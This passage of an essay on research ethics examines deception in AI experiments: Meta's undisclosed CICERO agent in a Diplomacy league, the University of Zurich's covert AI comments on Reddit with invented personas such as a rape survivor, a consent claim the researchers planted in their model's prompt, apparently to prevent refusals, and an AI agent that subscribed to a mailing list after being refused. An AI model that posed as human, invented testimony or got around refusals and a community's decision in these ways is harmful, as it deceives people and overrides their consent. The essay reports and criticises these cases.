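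The survey also casts doubt on how much trust the rule has built. Only 27 per cent of the students knew that their laboratory banned deception, and 21 per cent thought that it never deceived anyone. A quarter said they would take part less often if they knew the laboratory was deceiving them. The true share may be higher, since people who dislike being misled are probably less likely to stay on the laboratory's list of participants and answer its surveys.

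### What disbelief costs in participants

A numerical example makes the public-good argument easier to judge. Suppose an honest investigator pairs volunteers with human debaters and measures how far the debate shifts their opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group without a debate. The true shift is 5 points, but a share *p* of the volunteers have met so many fake partners that they assume this one is a bot, stop listening and do not change their opinions. The average shift is then (1 − *p*) × 5, which is 4 points if *p* is 0.2.

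Smaller effects need larger samples. To compare two equal groups, an investigator needs about

*n* = 2(*a* + *b*)²σ² / *d*²

people in each, where *d* is the effect and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely opinions vary. The constants *a* and *b* depend on how often she is willing to see an effect that isn't there or miss one that is. By convention they are 1.96 and 0.84. Since *n* depends on the square of *d*, shrinking the effect to (1 − *p*)*d* multiplies the sample by 1/(1 − *p*)². With *p* at 0.2, this is 1/0.64, or about 1.56. If σ is 20 points, each group grows from about 250 people to about 390.

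The formula assumes that disbelievers show no effect, that the spread of opinions stays the same, and that disbelievers would have been as persuadable as anyone else if they had believed the instructions. If disbelievers argue back and move half as far in the opposite direction, the average effect falls to 70 per cent of its true size and the sample must roughly double. If they respond like everyone else, as the suspicious players in Krasnow's games did, no extra participants are needed. A larger sample doesn't correct the estimate. It lets the investigator reliably detect an average shift of 4 points, but the shift among people who believed her was 5.

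The value of *p* is uncertain. In the first of Rahwan's experiments, 17 per cent of participants suspected some deception, but only 4 per cent doubted the stated purpose. The sample would have to be 1.45 times as large if *p* is the first figure, and 1.09 times as large if it is the second. Researchers usually measure *p* by asking participants afterwards whether they suspected anything, but *Suspicion About Suspicion Probes* describes several problems with such questions. Dropping everyone who reports suspicion does not help if the debate itself made some people suspicious, because the two groups are then no longer comparable.

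The same formula shows how a small loss of trust adds up. If one large deceptive study raised *p* in a pool from 0.17 to 0.18, every later study that depends on belief would need about 2.5 per cent more people. A hundred such studies that would each have recruited 500 people would then need about 1,200 extra participants in total, and the investigator who caused the rise would pay for none of them. The size of this rise is hypothetical, and the evidence so far suggests that the actual effect is close to zero for many tasks. Experiments that depend on what people believe about their partner are the most likely exception.

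### Whether the rule still makes sense online

Gneezy argues that the case for the rule is much weaker on the internet. A student who visits an economics laboratory can learn that its investigators tell the truth. An online participant may do a psychologist's study in the morning and an economist's in the afternoon without knowing which is which. Only 11 per cent of the people in Rahwan's second experiment said they had never been deceived in a study. If participants expect to be misled anyway, an economist gains little by telling them the truth.

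He would keep the strict rule in physical laboratories and relax it online, where investigators could not state falsehoods but could mislead in other ways if the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. He also mentions the possibility of an online laboratory with strict rules that every participant knows.

His account of online pools is convincing, but it supports the second proposal better than the first. Deceptive studies need trusting participants as much as honest ones do. If volunteers already doubt what investigators tell them, they will also doubt that the chatbot is a person, and the deception will be less effective. Hilbig and Thielmann draw the opposite conclusion from the move online, because people who close the browser early never learn the truth.

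Economists also share these participant pools with researchers in human-computer interaction, who have no rule against deception. *The AI behind the curtain* (Collins, 2026) describes studies in which the supposed AI did not exist. In one, participants chose low-carbohydrate substitutes for meal ingredients with help from an "AI" whose answers the investigators had prepared to be right 75 per cent of the time. In another, human workers played chatbots that the investigators described to participants as modelled on a toddler, a recent graduate or a trained professional.

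Other investigators used a real model but misdescribed it. One team told participants that its model was 85 per cent accurate and chose practice examples that matched this figure. In the main task, only 58.3 per cent of the predictions participants saw were right, partly because the team had reversed some of them. The team wanted to study people's tendency to rely too heavily on an AI's advice. As Collins observes, people who have just been told and shown that an adviser is reliable have good reason to follow it, so the lie made the result harder to interpret.

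Collins adds that findings from a fake AI apply to real ones only if participants believed the fake was real and behaved as they would with a real one, and researchers seldom check either. Researchers used to excuse faking the AI by saying that a working system took too much effort to build. Language models have largely removed that excuse, although an investigator who uses one gives up exact control over its mistakes.

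### Ways to avoid the lie

The simplest alternative is for the investigator to tell participants the real odds, such as an even chance of debating a human or an AI, and then assign partners at random with those odds. Everyone starts with the same accurate belief, so differences between the two groups come from what the partners said and how they said it. This design shows how people behave when they are unsure about their partner, and they may behave differently when they are certain. The investigator can make them nearly certain by announcing a 90 per cent chance of a human, but then needs about 1,000 volunteers to get 100 conversations with the AI.

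Another method uses payment to encourage participants to take their choices seriously. Gneezy describes experiments by Catherine Eckel and Rick Wilson on how status affects learning, in which participants faced both real and simulated opponents. The investigators told participants this and paid them only for the games against real opponents. A player who cannot tell which games count has a reason to treat each one as real. Bardsley's conditional information lottery works similarly. The investigator hides one genuine task among several fictitious ones, and participants know that only the genuine one affects their pay. Both methods suit games with monetary payoffs but transfer less well to persuasion, because people cannot limit an opinion to the paid rounds.

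If an investigator needs the same words in every conversation, she can replay messages that a real person wrote in an earlier session and tell participants that's what they are. Participants can read and respond to the recorded messages, but they can't have a free conversation with them. Hersch mentions economists who study lying by giving one participant a financial reason to mislead another, so the investigator's own statements remain true. An AI opponent could replace the participant who lies, but the investigator would then be more responsible for the lies because she wrote its instructions.

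Researchers can study some questions without a working AI. Alekseev and Strobel (2026), in *A taxonomy of AI experiments*, distinguish four types of experiment. In the first, the AI is only a label in a described scenario. In the second, investigators build a simple system for the study. The other two use systems made for other purposes, such as ChatGPT, one in a controlled setting and the other where people normally use them. An investigator can avoid deception by presenting a hypothetical scenario as hypothetical, or by building a simple program with the exact error rate she wants and describing it accurately. A study of how well a language model bluffs needs the real model, but the investigator rarely has to describe it falsely.

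### The two disciplines on four designs

The table shows how the rules of both disciplines apply to four ways of pitting people against an AI. The verdicts for psychology are based on the APA standard and the practice of ethics committees. The verdicts for economics are based on the journals' ban on deception, with both the stricter and looser readings given where economists disagree.

| Design | Psychology | Experimental economics |
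|---|---|---|
| Participants know that the opponent is an AI and that it may lie | Permitted. The investigator should correct false beliefs that she knows remain | Permitted, provided that the rules and payments are as described |
| The investigator does not mention that the partner is an AI | Often permitted as incomplete disclosure. Universities differ on debriefing | Disputed. Acceptable on Hey's definition, but not under COBE Lab's policy if the aim is to mislead |
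| The investigator says that the partner is human | Permitted only if the study's value justifies it and no honest design is feasible, with debriefing | Forbidden |
| An AI adviser has a hidden motive | Often permitted as incomplete disclosure. If the investigator calls the adviser impartial, the conditions for deception apply | Disputed if she only stays silent about the motive. Forbidden if she calls the adviser impartial |

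The disciplines agree on the first design and differ most on the third. The hidden motive is the hardest case, because an investigator can describe it as part of her hypothesis, which both disciplines allow her to withhold. Suppose an AI that helps people choose a savings account has been told to steer them towards one bank. Krawczyk counts a deliberate omission as deceptive if participants do not realise that something is missing, and the missing fact would probably change what they do or make them less willing to take part. Omitting the bank's name might not meet this test, but omitting the motive clearly does, since few people would treat a salesman's advice like a friend's.

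An investigator can satisfy both disciplines by telling all participants that some advisers have a stake in their choice and others do not, and then assigning advisers at random. But participants who have been warned will be more wary than people who have not, so the experiment will probably underestimate how well an adviser with a stake persuades people who get no warning.

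## CICERO: an undisclosed AI player in an online Diplomacy league

Psychologists and economists wrote their research ethics rules mainly for people who volunteer for a study, but in 2022 researchers at Meta tested an AI called CICERO on people who had signed up to play the board game Diplomacy online.

In Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power in 1901 and compete for territory. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs, then submit their orders simultaneously. Players rarely make much progress without an ally, but no agreement is binding. Meta AI explains in its summary of the rules that "players can misrepresent their plans and double-deal".

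Meta's CICERO combined a planner with a language model trained on messages from 40,408 games between people. The planner predicted what the other players would do, then chose moves for CICERO and for the player it was messaging. The language model wrote a message to fit those moves. CICERO was fairly honest for a Diplomacy player because its messages usually matched what it planned to do when it sent them. But it could change its plans later, and a filter blocked messages that gave away too much. The players' main false belief was that a person was writing to them.

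In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe entering CICERO in 40 games of a fast-paced league on webDiplomacy.net between 19 August and 13 October 2022. CICERO averaged 25.8 per cent of the points per game, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4 per cent. It also won a tournament within the league, which a person would presumably have won otherwise. The games lasted 72 hours in total, with six opponents in each, so they took up to about 430 hours of other people's time.

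### What the players knew, and when

Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) write in their paper's supplement that webDiplomacy tells its users that it takes part in AI research and that certain game modes let them play against AI agents. Nobody told the players that a particular game included an agent, and the league hid usernames during play.

After the experiments ended, the team told all participants that they had played against an AI, asked for permission to publish their conversations and offered ways to get in touch. The team says it followed the example of *Refine and Imitate* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2020), which tested a chatbot that persuades people to donate money. The supplement's discussion of ethics mentions neither consent before play nor approval by an ethics committee.

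Anyone who played on the first day waited at least nearly eight weeks to learn that CICERO was an AI. The supplement's list of scores shows that 45 of the 82 opponents played against CICERO more than once, and two of them did so 11 times. If the team had told each person after their first game with CICERO, those 45 could have decided whether to play it again. But in such a small league the news would have spread quickly, and the test would no longer have been blind.

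### The case for a blind test

The team gave two reasons for not telling players that CICERO was an AI. The first was to see how well it could pass as a person. During the games, no one sent a message suggesting they thought they were playing an AI, and only one player voiced a suspicion, in a chat after a game.

In the usual Turing test, the judge knows that a hidden partner may be a machine and tries to work out whether it is. Meta's team instead tested whether people notice a machine when they have no reason to look for one. This is worth knowing because undisclosed bots exist, and warning the players would have made it impossible to find out. But the result is narrow, because players had five minutes per turn to negotiate with six others, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure helped to hide CICERO's mistakes.

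### The fear that players would hunt the bot

The second reason was that players who knew about CICERO would try to identify it and favour it or gang up on it, which would make its score meaningless. In earlier experiments without messages, some players had told the team that they tried to find the agent to attack it, though they often failed.

Brown and colleagues cite *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) for this, but its human opponents were invited experts playing a two-player version, so they did not have to work out which player was the AI. The remark better fits a later tournament, described by Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They recruited 62 people for 200 games without messages and told them that every game included one AI, but not which player it was. One of their agents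 still came first among the 43 humans and agents who played at least five games.

So some of the same researchers had already run a version of the experiment in which they told players about the AI, and it had won even though players hunted it. They had also tested an earlier agent in secret. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes the agent's 116 anonymous games on webDiplomacy, also without messages, and mentions no notice to the players.

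The tournament in which players were told an AI was taking part doesn't settle the question, because the agent sent no messages and players trying to identify it had little evidence. CICERO sent about 130 messages per game, any of which might have revealed that it was an AI.

### The same AI with the players told

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, later tested CICERO openly. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums, explained the purpose of the study, obtained consent and an ethics committee's approval, and paid at least $70 for a game of about three hours. The players knew beforehand that they would face an AI, and throughout the game they guessed which of the others were CICERO. They also marked any message they sent or received that they considered a lie, which could include broken promises, hedging about alliances and anything else they felt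 was deceptive.

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, but it also held most of the places. Each game had only two to four people, and copies of CICERO filled the other places, 99 of the 168 in all. If every player had been equally good, CICERO would have won about 14 games.

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people can reliably identify CICERO once they know such agents exist. They scored players' guesses with an F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when players find the AIs without accusing people. The score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. But roughly two in three of each person's opponents were CICERO, so somebody who guessed "CICERO" every time would score about 0.8 on the standard calculation. The rise suggests players learned something, but the final score is weak evidence that they could tell CICERO from a person.

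The messages show more clearly that people treated CICERO differently:

| | CICERO | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from this sender that people marked as lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Messages from this sender to people that software flagged as broken promises | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| This sender's attempts to persuade people that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |
| Messages to this recipient that people admitted were lies | 5.3% | 2.0% |

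The last row differs from the figures in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, which are 3.7 and 0.6 per cent. Those are shares of all the messages people sent, and people wrote to CICERO more than twice as often as to one another. Dividing instead by the number of messages sent to each kind of player reduces the ratio from about six to less than three.

People suspected CICERO of lying twice as often as they suspected one another, although it apparently broke its promises less often than they did. The figures for broken promises are rough, since only about half of the cases the software flagged were real. Players' suspicions were even less accurate. They marked 162 messages from other people as lies, but only five were lies by the sender's own account.

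This gives Meta's second reason some support, since people who knew about the AI distrusted it and lied to it more. But Wongkamjan and colleagues had no comparison group of uninformed players, so the distrust may have come from CICERO's messages rather than the warning. Hunting would also have done less damage in games where the AIs usually outnumbered the people. None of these studies put one talking AI among six people who knew it was there. Meta's fear was reasonable but unproven, and its team could have tested it by telling players about the AI in some of its 40 games and comparing the scores.

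### Whether a general notice is consent

The case for the website's general notice is that it told users that AI research took place on webDiplomacy and that AI agents played there, so anyone who strongly objected could have gone elsewhere. The stakes were also low in a game between anonymous strangers, and the website's software removed personal details from messages before CICERO received them.

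However, a notice that certain game modes offer AI opponents suggests that the others do not. A player who read it carefully and then joined an ordinary league might have become more confident that her opponents were human. How strongly the notice suggested this depends on its exact wording, which Brown and colleagues only paraphrase. Taking part in AI research can also mean many things. WebDiplomacy had given Meta's team the records of 125,261 past games, and a user could easily have thought the notice referred to something like that.

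A person can consent to an experiment only if she knows that she is in one, or at least that she may be. The organisers could have met this condition by using Um's method of telling participants the possibilities and announcing that any game in the league might include an AI. The general notice makes the omission less serious but doesn't amount to consent.

### Whether agreeing to a game of bluff is consent

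A better defence is that bluffing is part of the game. Diplomacy players willingly spend two hours with strangers who may lie to them, and because usernames are hidden, they have also agreed not to know who they are dealing with. If a player accepts being lied to by a person about an attack on Norway, it is hard to see how a mostly honest program wrongs her.

But she accepted only that the other players might deceive her about their plans. The organisers decide who may play, and she does not expect them to bluff about it, just as the detective at the science festival does not expect the operators to lie about the rules. Hidden usernames conceal which person is playing without suggesting that an opponent may be an AI.

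Many players would probably want to know if an opponent is an AI. In the 2024 survey, 52 per cent of the 42 responses disagreed with the statement "I enjoy talking with the AIs" and only 14 per cent agreed, although these players had faced several copies of the AI at once. Knowing also affects how people play. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied to CICERO more because they believed it would not hold a grudge.

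Meta's second reason for not disclosing the AI, that the team expected players to act differently if they knew, counts against both forms of implied consent. If the team was right, the AI's presence mattered to the players, and hiding it kept them from making a choice they would otherwise have made. If the team was wrong, it had little reason to hide the AI, except to see whether unsuspecting people would notice it.

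The harm was small, since the players lost some time and perhaps a few places in a ranking, and they eventually learned that one player was an AI. Keeping this from them during the games was still wrong, and probably avoidable.

### How the two disciplines would judge it

Under the psychologists' Standard 8.07, the study's value is easy to defend and severe distress was unlikely. It is harder to show that the study met the requirement that no honest procedure be feasible. The organisers could have announced that one league game in four would include an AI, if the league had enough ordinary games to make this true. Any given opponent would then have had a 1 in 24 chance of being the AI, which is probably too low to make trying to identify it worthwhile, and people who disliked the idea could have sat out. The team would have needed to run at least a pilot to show that this design failed.

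Meta's team disclosed the AI to the players at about the last moment the standard allows. The supplement doesn't mention any offer to let them withdraw their data. It lists scores for all 82 opponents, without names, so the team evidently removed nobody's results.

The US federal rules would probably not have applied to a study that Meta funded itself. If they had, the study would not have qualified for the exemption for harmless interventions, because the players never agreed to take part in research or to be misled. An ethics committee could have waived consent, since the risk was low and the players received an explanation afterwards, but only if it accepted that the team could not practicably have done the research without a waiver.

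Economists would disagree about whether the team deceived players. On Hey's definition it did not, because it never told anyone that all the players were human. Under COBE Lab's stricter policy, the team's silence counts as deception if it was meant to deceive. The team's first reason for the silence shows that intention, because it wanted to see whether people would take CICERO for a person. Its second reason meets Krawczyk's test for a deceptive omission, because the team expected people to play differently if they knew about the AI. A journal that applied COBE Lab's or Krawczyk's standard could have cited the team's own defence as grounds to reject the paper.

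## The University of Zurich's covert AI comments on Reddit

WebDiplomacy at least told its users that it took part in AI research. Two years after CICERO's games, University of Zurich researchers tested persuasive AI on an online forum that banned undisclosed AI, and told the forum only after they had finished. This was a covert field experiment, which is run in a real setting on people who do not know they are being studied.

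r/ChangeMyView, a forum on the discussion site Reddit, has almost four million users. Users post opinions, and others try to talk them out of those opinions. If a reply changes a poster's mind, even partly, the poster awards its writer a "delta", a public mark that the forum counts.

### How the experiment worked

The team described its methods in an anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Between November 2024 and March 2025, it used semi-automated accounts to comment on 1,061 posts. Software filtered out posts that required knowledge of anything after 2023, then assigned the rest at random to three arms:

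- Generic: the model that wrote the reply saw only the post.
- Personalised: a second model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed her gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The model that wrote the reply received these guesses.
- Community-aligned: the team trained a model on past comments that had earned deltas, so that it would match the forum's style.

For every post, the models wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model chose a winner by comparing them in pairs. An account posted the winning reply after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours. The team said that one of its members checked every comment for harmful or unethical content.

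| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Ordinary users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

Press reports give higher comment counts than the team's abstract. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* mentions more than 1,700 comments. The team wrote the abstract while the experiment was still running, which may explain the difference.

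The AI's delta rates are based on only 478 of the 1,061 posts, because the team discarded posts that later disappeared from the forum. Discarding them probably doesn't explain the AI's lead. If the three arms were equally large, the AI comments earned about 70 deltas on the remaining posts. Even if they had earned none on the discarded posts, their overall rate would be 6.6 per cent, more than twice the rate for ordinary users.

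The comparison with people is still rough. The human rate includes hastily written comments, while each AI comment had been chosen over 15 others. The team partly addressed this by comparing the AI comments with those of the forum's most successful debaters, and the personalised arm did better than 98 per cent of them. But a delta records only what a user said in public at the time, and the user may have believed something else a month later. The comparison also assumes that nobody else on the forum was using AI, as The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) points out.

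The team reports that no user said they suspected an AI had written its comments. But Reddit's administrators had removed some of the accounts for breaking the site's terms before the researchers revealed themselves, so the accounts did not go entirely unnoticed.

### Invented survivors and counsellors

The planned instructions, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, barred the model from lying about facts but let it make up a persona and past experiences. In a discussion of sexual violence against men, one account called itself "a male survivor of (willing to call it) statutory rape" and said it happened when he was 15 and the woman was 22. Another claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. In *META*, the forum's volunteer moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) also list a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed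 to Black Lives Matter and a patient whom a foreign hospital had treated badly. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) later found first-person identity claims in 42.9 per cent of 1,532 released comments.

Readers can judge an argument for themselves, but they have to take a personal experience on trust, even if it is invented. Suppose a woman proposes paying physics teachers more, and someone replies that English teachers would resent it. She can weigh that objection without knowing who wrote it. If the writer adds that he taught English for twenty years and watched the resentment build, she has to take his word for it because she can't check the story. If the story is about a rape, she won't even try to check it, out of decency.

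The instruction to invent experiences but not facts makes little sense, because whether somebody suffered abuse at 15 is a fact, and the Reddit account offered it as evidence. In this experiment the AI's deception was also the researchers' deception, because the comments misled participants about who they were talking to.

The presenter of Alabama Public Radio's *A controversial experiment on Reddit reveals the persuasive powers of AI* (2025) observed that people lie about themselves on Reddit all the time, but those people also wrong their readers. Unlike Diplomacy players, r/ChangeMyView users have not agreed to be bluffed. Researchers also owe more to the people they study than anonymous strangers owe each other.

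The invented identities also affected people who never used the forum. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) says the marginalised groups impersonated by the accounts were among those wronged. The account posing as a Black man wrote that being Black was an excellent topic for playing the victim. A reader who believed the account was real came away with false evidence about what Black people think.

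One member of the team checked the survivor's story, so the team can't say, as investigators who let a model improvise can, that it did not foresee the model's words. The invented identities also made the results less useful. The team did not compare comments that claimed an identity with comments that didn't, so the delta rates don't show whether good arguments or fake testimony changed people's minds.

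### Profiles without permission

The researchers told the model, in their instructions for guessing users' traits, that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", according to the text reproduced in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The users had done neither. The researchers presumably wrote the sentence to keep the model from refusing, which suggests that they expected an objection about consent. Matt Hodgkinson of the Directory of Open Access Journals asked whether chatbots "have better ethics than universities", as quoted in Coleman's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*.

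Someone who mentions her age in a thread about mortgages and her city in a thread about football has not agreed to let an opponent use both to try to change her mind about immigration. The defence of profiling, that the posts were public, does not address this. She also had no chance to correct a wrong guess about her.

The profiles seem to have done very little to make the comments more persuasive. Personalised comments earned deltas 1.2 percentage points more often than generic ones, and with roughly 160 posts in each arm, that gap could easily be chance. The researchers could not have known this beforehand, but they could have made the sentence about consent true by asking volunteers to donate their posting histories.

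### A committee that could only advise

An ethics committee at the university reviewed the study in April 2024 as one of four studies in a project on whether AI can reduce political polarisation. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee considered the study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. Following the last recommendation would have prevented the team from running the experiment as it did.

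The Zurich committee's opinions, however, are not binding. The university told Retraction Watch that researchers are responsible for carrying out and publishing their projects. An American review board could have refused permission for the study. The Zurich team ignored at least the committee's advice about the platform's rules, yet wrote in its abstract that the committee had approved the study.

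The ethics committee may not have seen the most troubling parts of the study. According to the CMV Mod Team, the researchers first planned to use values-based arguments, then switched to personalised and fine-tuned ones without going back to the committee. They had cited a provision that lets a group apply before it has settled the details of each study.

On 17 March 2025 the researchers told the moderators what they had done. The moderators complained to the university, which replied that it had given the principal investigator a formal warning. It also defended publication, saying that the project yielded important insights and that "the risks (e.g. trauma etc.) are minimal". The moderators told the forum on 26 April.

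Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands against the university and the team. Within days the researchers decided not to publish, and in early May they apologised and promised not to repeat the experiment. Their names are still not public. One of them told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

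The university said it would investigate, and its committee intends to consult online communities before future experiments. As of late 2026, neither the university nor Reddit appears to have announced the result of an inquiry or a lawsuit. Reddit said it would do more to verify that its users are human, as Marketplace reported in *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025). Reddit still asks for proof that a user is human only when it suspects an account, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026).

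The moderators had pressed for the study not to be published, to deter other teams from expecting a paper from similar conduct. This is a fair reason, but the abstract circulates anyway, and without a full paper other researchers cannot check its striking percentages.

### Testing the researchers' defence

The researchers defended themselves by arguing that the question was important, that only unsuspecting people would react realistically, that the risk was low, and that no other design would have worked.

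Hardly anyone disputes that the question matters. The moderators said the experiment showed nothing new, and the philosopher Christian Tarsney told The Atlantic that the general finding agrees with laboratory results. That is a little unfair to the researchers, since a field experiment is worth running partly to learn whether laboratory results hold outside the laboratory. The better criticism is that the study mixed arguments with fake testimony, which made it a poor way to answer an important question.

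Later evidence supports the Zurich researchers' distrust of experiments in which people sit down to be persuaded, and so strengthens the case for realistic studies. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots. One argued against the participant's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without announcing that it was doing so. After eight weeks, it had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also argues that results from studies do not carry over to the real world.

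People post on r/ChangeMyView because they want counterarguments, and they award a "delta" to commenters who change their minds. Propagandists rarely find such a willing audience, so the delta rates are weak evidence of how AI would sway people who hadn't asked for counterarguments. Kalla came closer to ordinary conditions with a chatbot he had built himself, without entering anyone's forum.

The researchers could defend the study as low-risk because many of the topics were mild, such as whether pit bulls are dangerous and whether young adults should live with their parents. They also said that no comment advocated a harmful position. But one account argued that the theory that a controlled demolition brought down the Twin Towers had some merit, and another accused members of a religious group of causing hundreds of deaths.

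Nobody measured distress, so the university's statement that the risk of trauma was minimal is a guess. Survivors are likely to take part in a discussion of sexual violence against men, and one who confided in the invented survivor would have good reason to feel betrayed. Casey Fiesler, who studies ethics and online communities, rejected the "low risk" label in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* and cited the users' reaction as evidence of harm. A moderator told The Atlantic that the users' anger at being deceived surprised the researchers. That anger may not last, but the researchers should have expected it.

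The researchers' weakest defence is that no other design was feasible. They told the moderators that disclosing the AI would have ruined the study. Labelling each comment may have done so, but the researchers could have asked the moderators in private without alerting the posters. The moderators say they would have refused. An expected refusal is a reason to change the design or run the study elsewhere, but it doesn't show that asking was infeasible.

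Other designs existed, although none was a perfect substitute. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. This harms no one, but it cannot measure whether the person who wrote a post would change their mind. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI with people directly. They ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and found that AI persuaded better than champion debaters and professional canvassers. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested a discussion bot that they openly labelled as AI. The University of Zurich's own political science department partly funded their study. They measured the variety of people's arguments rather than changes of mind, but their design shows that a bot can affect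 a discussion even when people are told it is AI.

### Harm to the forum

The AI comments could harm even members of r/ChangeMyView who never read one. Members had agreed to argue with other people, and the rule against undisclosed AI protected that agreement. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking with bots and, if they didn't, "can the community serve its mission?" People who suspect that their opponent is a program have less reason to answer carefully, and even less reason to admit that the opponent changed their minds.

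Some readers of Retraction Watch's article replied that Reddit is already full of bots, so this trust was misplaced. They may be right about the bots, and if so, the experiment exposed a weakness that members are better off knowing about. But it also added to the problem, and the researchers could have warned the forum about bots without posting 1,000 AI comments.

Doubt spread only when the moderators told members about the experiment, but the researchers had always planned to disclose it. An honest estimate of the experiment's risks therefore had to include what members would feel and do when they found out.

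The forum also depends on unpaid work. The moderators spent more than a month dealing with the researchers and the university, then had to explain the affair to everyone else. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* notes that volunteers bear the burden of keeping such spaces human. The researchers also relied on members' work, training one of their models on comments that members had written to persuade one another.

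Ethics rules written for individuals cover little of this. A committee that considers only the risk to each poster will see many small risks and may overlook the risk to the forum as a whole. A forum therefore needs its own say, separate from its members' individual consent. Moderators are the obvious people to ask, because they maintain the rules and can grant an exception, but they can't consent to the profiling of a member's posts on her behalf.

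A smaller incident in autumn 2026 raised the same issue without any concealment of the AI. Kettemann, in *Klopft ein KI-Agent an die Tür*, describes an AI agent that applied to join the mailing list of the Association of Internet Researchers, which has about 7,500 subscribers. The association refused in early September, but the agent subscribed anyway through the automatic sign-up. It read the list for weeks and introduced itself as an AI on 15 October. The association removed it within hours. Labelling the AI did not help, because the community had already decided that it did not want one. Kettemann thinks the wrong was ignoring the refusal, and adds that public access to a conversation has never meant consent to every use of it.

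### How the two disciplines would judge it

The study fails at least one requirement of the American Psychological Association's Standard 8.07, which allows deception only when no honest procedure is feasible. Even if the researchers had to hide the AI, they did not need it to pose as a rape victim. They could have instructed the model to argue without claiming any personal experience, which would have removed the worst of the lies and made the results clearer.

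The researchers also handled the explanation afterwards poorly. They approached the moderators soon after the experiment and wanted to announce it to the forum. The moderators caused part of the delay by holding the news back for over a month while they waited for the university's answer. But a notice on the forum would not reach anyone who had left, and more than half of the posts the team had answered were already gone. The researchers knew the posters' usernames and could have written to each of them, offering to remove their data. Neither the abstract nor the moderators' account mentions such an offer.

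Under the US federal rules, the team would have needed a waiver of consent, which is available only for research that poses no more than minimal risk. A committee that gave serious weight to the invented identities could hardly have judged the risk minimal.

Most economics journals would have rejected the Zurich paper. The accounts' identities were explicit falsehoods, so they count as deception even on Hey's narrow definition. Economists do tend to accept unannounced field experiments, including audit studies of discrimination, but an audit study needs false identities so that the researcher can vary the supposed buyer's race or sex and compare how sellers respond. The Zurich accounts' identities served no such purpose.

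### What the moderators' agreement would have allowed

The moderators rejected this design after the fact, but they are open to research in general. One of them told Retraction Watch that they are "very happy to provide data and aid to researchers", especially those who ask beforehand, and supplied a list of earlier studies. Their rule bans undisclosed AI, so researchers may be able to negotiate with them over studies that disclose its use.

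In one possible design, the moderators would announce a trial lasting a fixed period. Anyone posting an opinion could tick a box to agree that one of the replies may come from an AI. The researchers would then randomly assign each of these posts a reply from either a model or a recruited human debater, and neither would use an invented identity. A few days later, the researchers would tell the poster which one she got. Only people who donated their posting histories would receive personalised replies.

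The researchers would need about 70 posts in each group to detect a difference between 17 and 3 per cent, by the usual formula for comparing two percentages. The warning would probably make people more guarded. If it halved the AI's rate to 8.5 per cent, each group would need about 280 posts, or 560 in all. The Zurich team commented on almost twice that many in four months, so the trial could take the same time if about half of the posters ticked the box. It would take longer if fewer did, or if many posts disappeared again.

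Such a trial could answer questions that the covert experiment could not. The researchers could contact posters a month later, including those whose posts had vanished, and ask whether they still held their new opinion. Random assignment would allow a stricter comparison than setting the AI's comments against whatever other users happened to write. The researchers could also ask people to guess who had written each reply, to measure how well they recognise an AI when they know that one may be present.

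The trial could not show how people respond when they suspect nothing, and those who ticked the box might be unusually open to AI. If the researchers thought that gap was important enough, they could have asked the moderators to allow an unannounced phase, though the moderators might still have refused.

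## Chatbots that argue for conspiracy theories, and whether debriefing undoes the effect

One of the Zurich accounts told Reddit users there was some merit in the theory that a controlled demolition brought down the Twin Towers. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, researchers had a chatbot argue for similar theories in conversations with more than a thousand people, but they asked for consent first and corrected the chatbot's claims before the session ended. Their results are the best available evidence on whether researchers can mislead people about the real world and then undo the effect.

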